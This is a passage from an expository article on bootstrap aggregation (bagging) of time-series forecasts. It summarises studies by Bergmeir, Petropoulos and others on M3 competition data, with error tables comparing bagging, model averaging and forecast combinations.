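| Monthly (1,428) | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.7 |

Bagging reduced the error by 6% on the yearly series without the transformation and by 3% on the monthly series with it. In rank-based statistical tests, the best bagged version was significantly better than both unbagged versions for yearly and monthly data. For monthly data, it also had a better average rank than every method in the competition, although its lead over the two closest was not significant.

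On the quarterly series, bagging raised the mean percentage error by about 2%, and none of the differences between the four methods was significant. But bagging without the transformation reduced the quarterly error by 2% when each series' error was divided by that of a simple seasonal forecast. These quarterly results don't support Bergmeir and colleagues' general conclusion that bagging consistently outperforms the basic methods. The journal article on the method, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2016), reports significant improvements in the forecasts.

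### Which part of bagging produces the gain

Bagging a time series changes the data each forecast starts from, the parameters and the selected model all at once. Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018) separated these effects in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, using 4,004 series from the M3 competition and an earlier competition, with 99 resampled versions of each series.

To isolate the choice of model, they counted how often AICc selected each model in the resamples, fitted those models to the original series, and averaged the forecasts, weighting each by how often its model was selected. To isolate the parameters, they kept the originally selected model, estimated its parameters from each resample, and used those values to forecast from the original series. To isolate the data, they kept both the model and its parameters fixed and forecast from each resampled series.

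They did this for exponential smoothing and for ARIMA models, a large family that includes the shop's autoregression. The next table gives the mean symmetric percentage error over all the series.

| Method | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Select one model | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| Full bagging | 13.70 | 14.04 |
| Vary only the model | 13.65 | 13.99 |
| Vary only the parameters | 13.76 | 14.45 |
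| Vary only the data | 13.95 | 14.48 |
| Weights from an information criterion | 13.60 | Not tested |

Varying only the model gave slightly lower errors than full bagging in both families. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bagging adds little because selection is stable. If AICc had selected the same model in nearly every resample, varying only the model would have given almost the same forecasts as selecting once.

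In one monthly series with 126 observations, AICc selected the original model in only 27 of the 99 resamples. The original model had no trend, but about a third of the resamples led to a model with one. This difference mattered because forecasts with and without a trend move further apart over time, and the researchers forecast monthly series up to 18 months ahead.

Petropoulos and colleagues report that an earlier method for bagging exponential smoothing (Cordeiro and Neves, 2009) kept the model selected for the original series in every resample and often failed to beat ordinary exponential smoothing. They suggest that it may have failed because it ignored uncertainty about the model.

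Full bagging reduced absolute error, noise included, by 1.4% for exponential smoothing and 4.6% for ARIMA. If every error shrank by the same proportion, squared error would fall by about 3% and 9%. These reductions are large compared with what the shop could expect from one doubtful coefficient. The ARIMA rule may gain more because it chooses among many more models, and because it also uses tests to decide whether to forecast the series itself or its changes, which can greatly alter the forecast.

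Forecasting from resampled series was often harmful. The next table shows three groups of series for which exponential smoothing gave clear results. The third group contains 174 series that are not yearly, quarterly or monthly.

| Series | Select one model | Full bagging | Vary only the model | Vary only the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3, monthly | 14.14 | 13.63 | 13.79 | 14.06 |
| Earlier competition, quarterly | 16.41 | 17.75 | 16.36 | 17.17 |
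| M3, other | 4.39 | 4.88 | 4.40 | 4.81 |

In the last two rows, full bagging increased the error by 8% and 11%. Varying only the data produced most of the increase in the last row and more than half of it in the row above. A likely reason is that exponential smoothing gives the latest observations the most weight. Resampling replaces the latest remainders with ones from other dates, so the forecasts start from the wrong level. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend fitting the selected models to the original series, which avoids this problem.

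They also found no significant relationship between the length of a series and the percentage gain from full bagging, for either family or at any frequency. In theory, bagging should matter less as data accumulate if the true coefficients stay fixed. But real series may acquire new doubtful features as they get longer, such as a change in trend. The gain also varies a great deal between series, which would make a weak relationship hard to detect.

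The results did not depend much on the resampling method, since two other bootstrap methods gave broadly the same ranking. Bagging also does not need many resamples. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a finding that the improvement for time series tapers off after about 50. In one of Breiman's classification problems, 10 resamples reduced the error rate from 29.1% to 21.8%, 25 reduced it to 19.4%, and 100 reduced it to 19.3%.

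### Bagging compared with other ways of averaging

For exponential smoothing, weights based on an information criterion gave the lowest overall error in the table. They require only one fit of each model, whereas bagging repeats the whole selection for every resample, so there is little reason to bag AICc where both methods are possible. However, the weights require a finite list of models, and there is no limit to the number of possible ARIMA models. Selection frequencies avoid this problem because they give weight only to the models that the rule selects.

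Kilian and Inoue (2005), in *How Useful is Bagging in Forecasting Economic Time Series?*, tested whether indicators of economic activity improve forecasts of US consumer price inflation. There were many correlated indicators, so a forecaster had to decide which to include. They compared bagging with other methods, including Bayesian model averaging, combinations of forecasts, methods that shrink the coefficients, and factor models, which summarise many indicators in a few variables. Bagged regressions were either almost as accurate as the best alternatives or more accurate.

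This result supports bagging in the setting where Breiman expected it to help, with many correlated candidate variables. It doesn't show that bagging is better than other methods that soften the choice between including and dropping a variable, such as shrinkage, which doesn't require resampling.

Averaging models from different families can improve forecasts more than bagging a single family. *A forecast ensemble benchmark* compares methods on the M3 series, including an equal-weight combination of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta. Theta is a simple method that did well in the M3 competition. The next table shows the benchmark's results beside those of Petropoulos and colleagues for bagged exponential smoothing.

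| M3 series | Bagged exponential smoothing | Average of three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 17.03 | 16.04 |
| Quarterly | 9.75 | 9.01 |
| Monthly | 13.63 | 13.54 |
| Other | 4.88 | 4.30 |

The two sets of results come from separate calculations, but their errors for ordinary exponential smoothing differ by at most 1% in every row. The average of three methods always has the lower error. It was the best of several combinations on these series, so its lead would probably be somewhat smaller on new data. The comparison still fits the first claim, that averaging helps most when predictions differ. Resampling produces variations on one family of models, while ARIMA and Theta can go wrong for different reasons than exponential smoothing does.

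### Doubtful choices and clear ones

Experiments on combining forecasts without bagging help explain why the results vary. *Combining time series models for forecasting* (2004) notes that selecting a time-series model is often unstable, which can make forecasts needlessly variable. It tests an algorithm called AFTER, which takes a weighted average of the candidate models' forecasts and updates the weights after each new observation. In simulations and on real data, AFTER forecast more accurately than selecting a single model in several settings, but not all.

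Chen and Yang (2007), in *Time Series Models for Forecasting*, compared a combining algorithm with selection by hypothesis tests. They noted that a test at the usual 5% level often favours the simpler model too strongly. For one coefficient and 150 observations, such a test is stricter than AIC and more lenient than BIC. They also proposed measures of how unstable the selection is, and recommended combining the forecasts when it is very unstable. They found that testing could do as well as combining, or better, when the selection was stable.

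The bagging experiments follow much the same pattern. Bagging helped substantially when many coefficients were doubtful, but not at all when three large effects stood out from the noise. It also improved on AIC and BIC in dose-finding trials where each criterion chose the wrong curve more often than the right one. The third claim is therefore correct for some uses of AIC and BIC, where the data make the choice clear, but neither criterion guarantees that they will.

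Bagging can fail to reduce the error even where averaging would help, so its failures don't always support the claim. On the quarterly M3 series, full bagging of exponential smoothing raised the percentage error from 9.60 to 9.75, but averaging with weights from an information criterion lowered it to 9.38. The increase under bagging therefore doesn't show that selection was already stable. On the scaled measure, bagging reduced the error by 2.4% and the weights reduced it by 2.6%.
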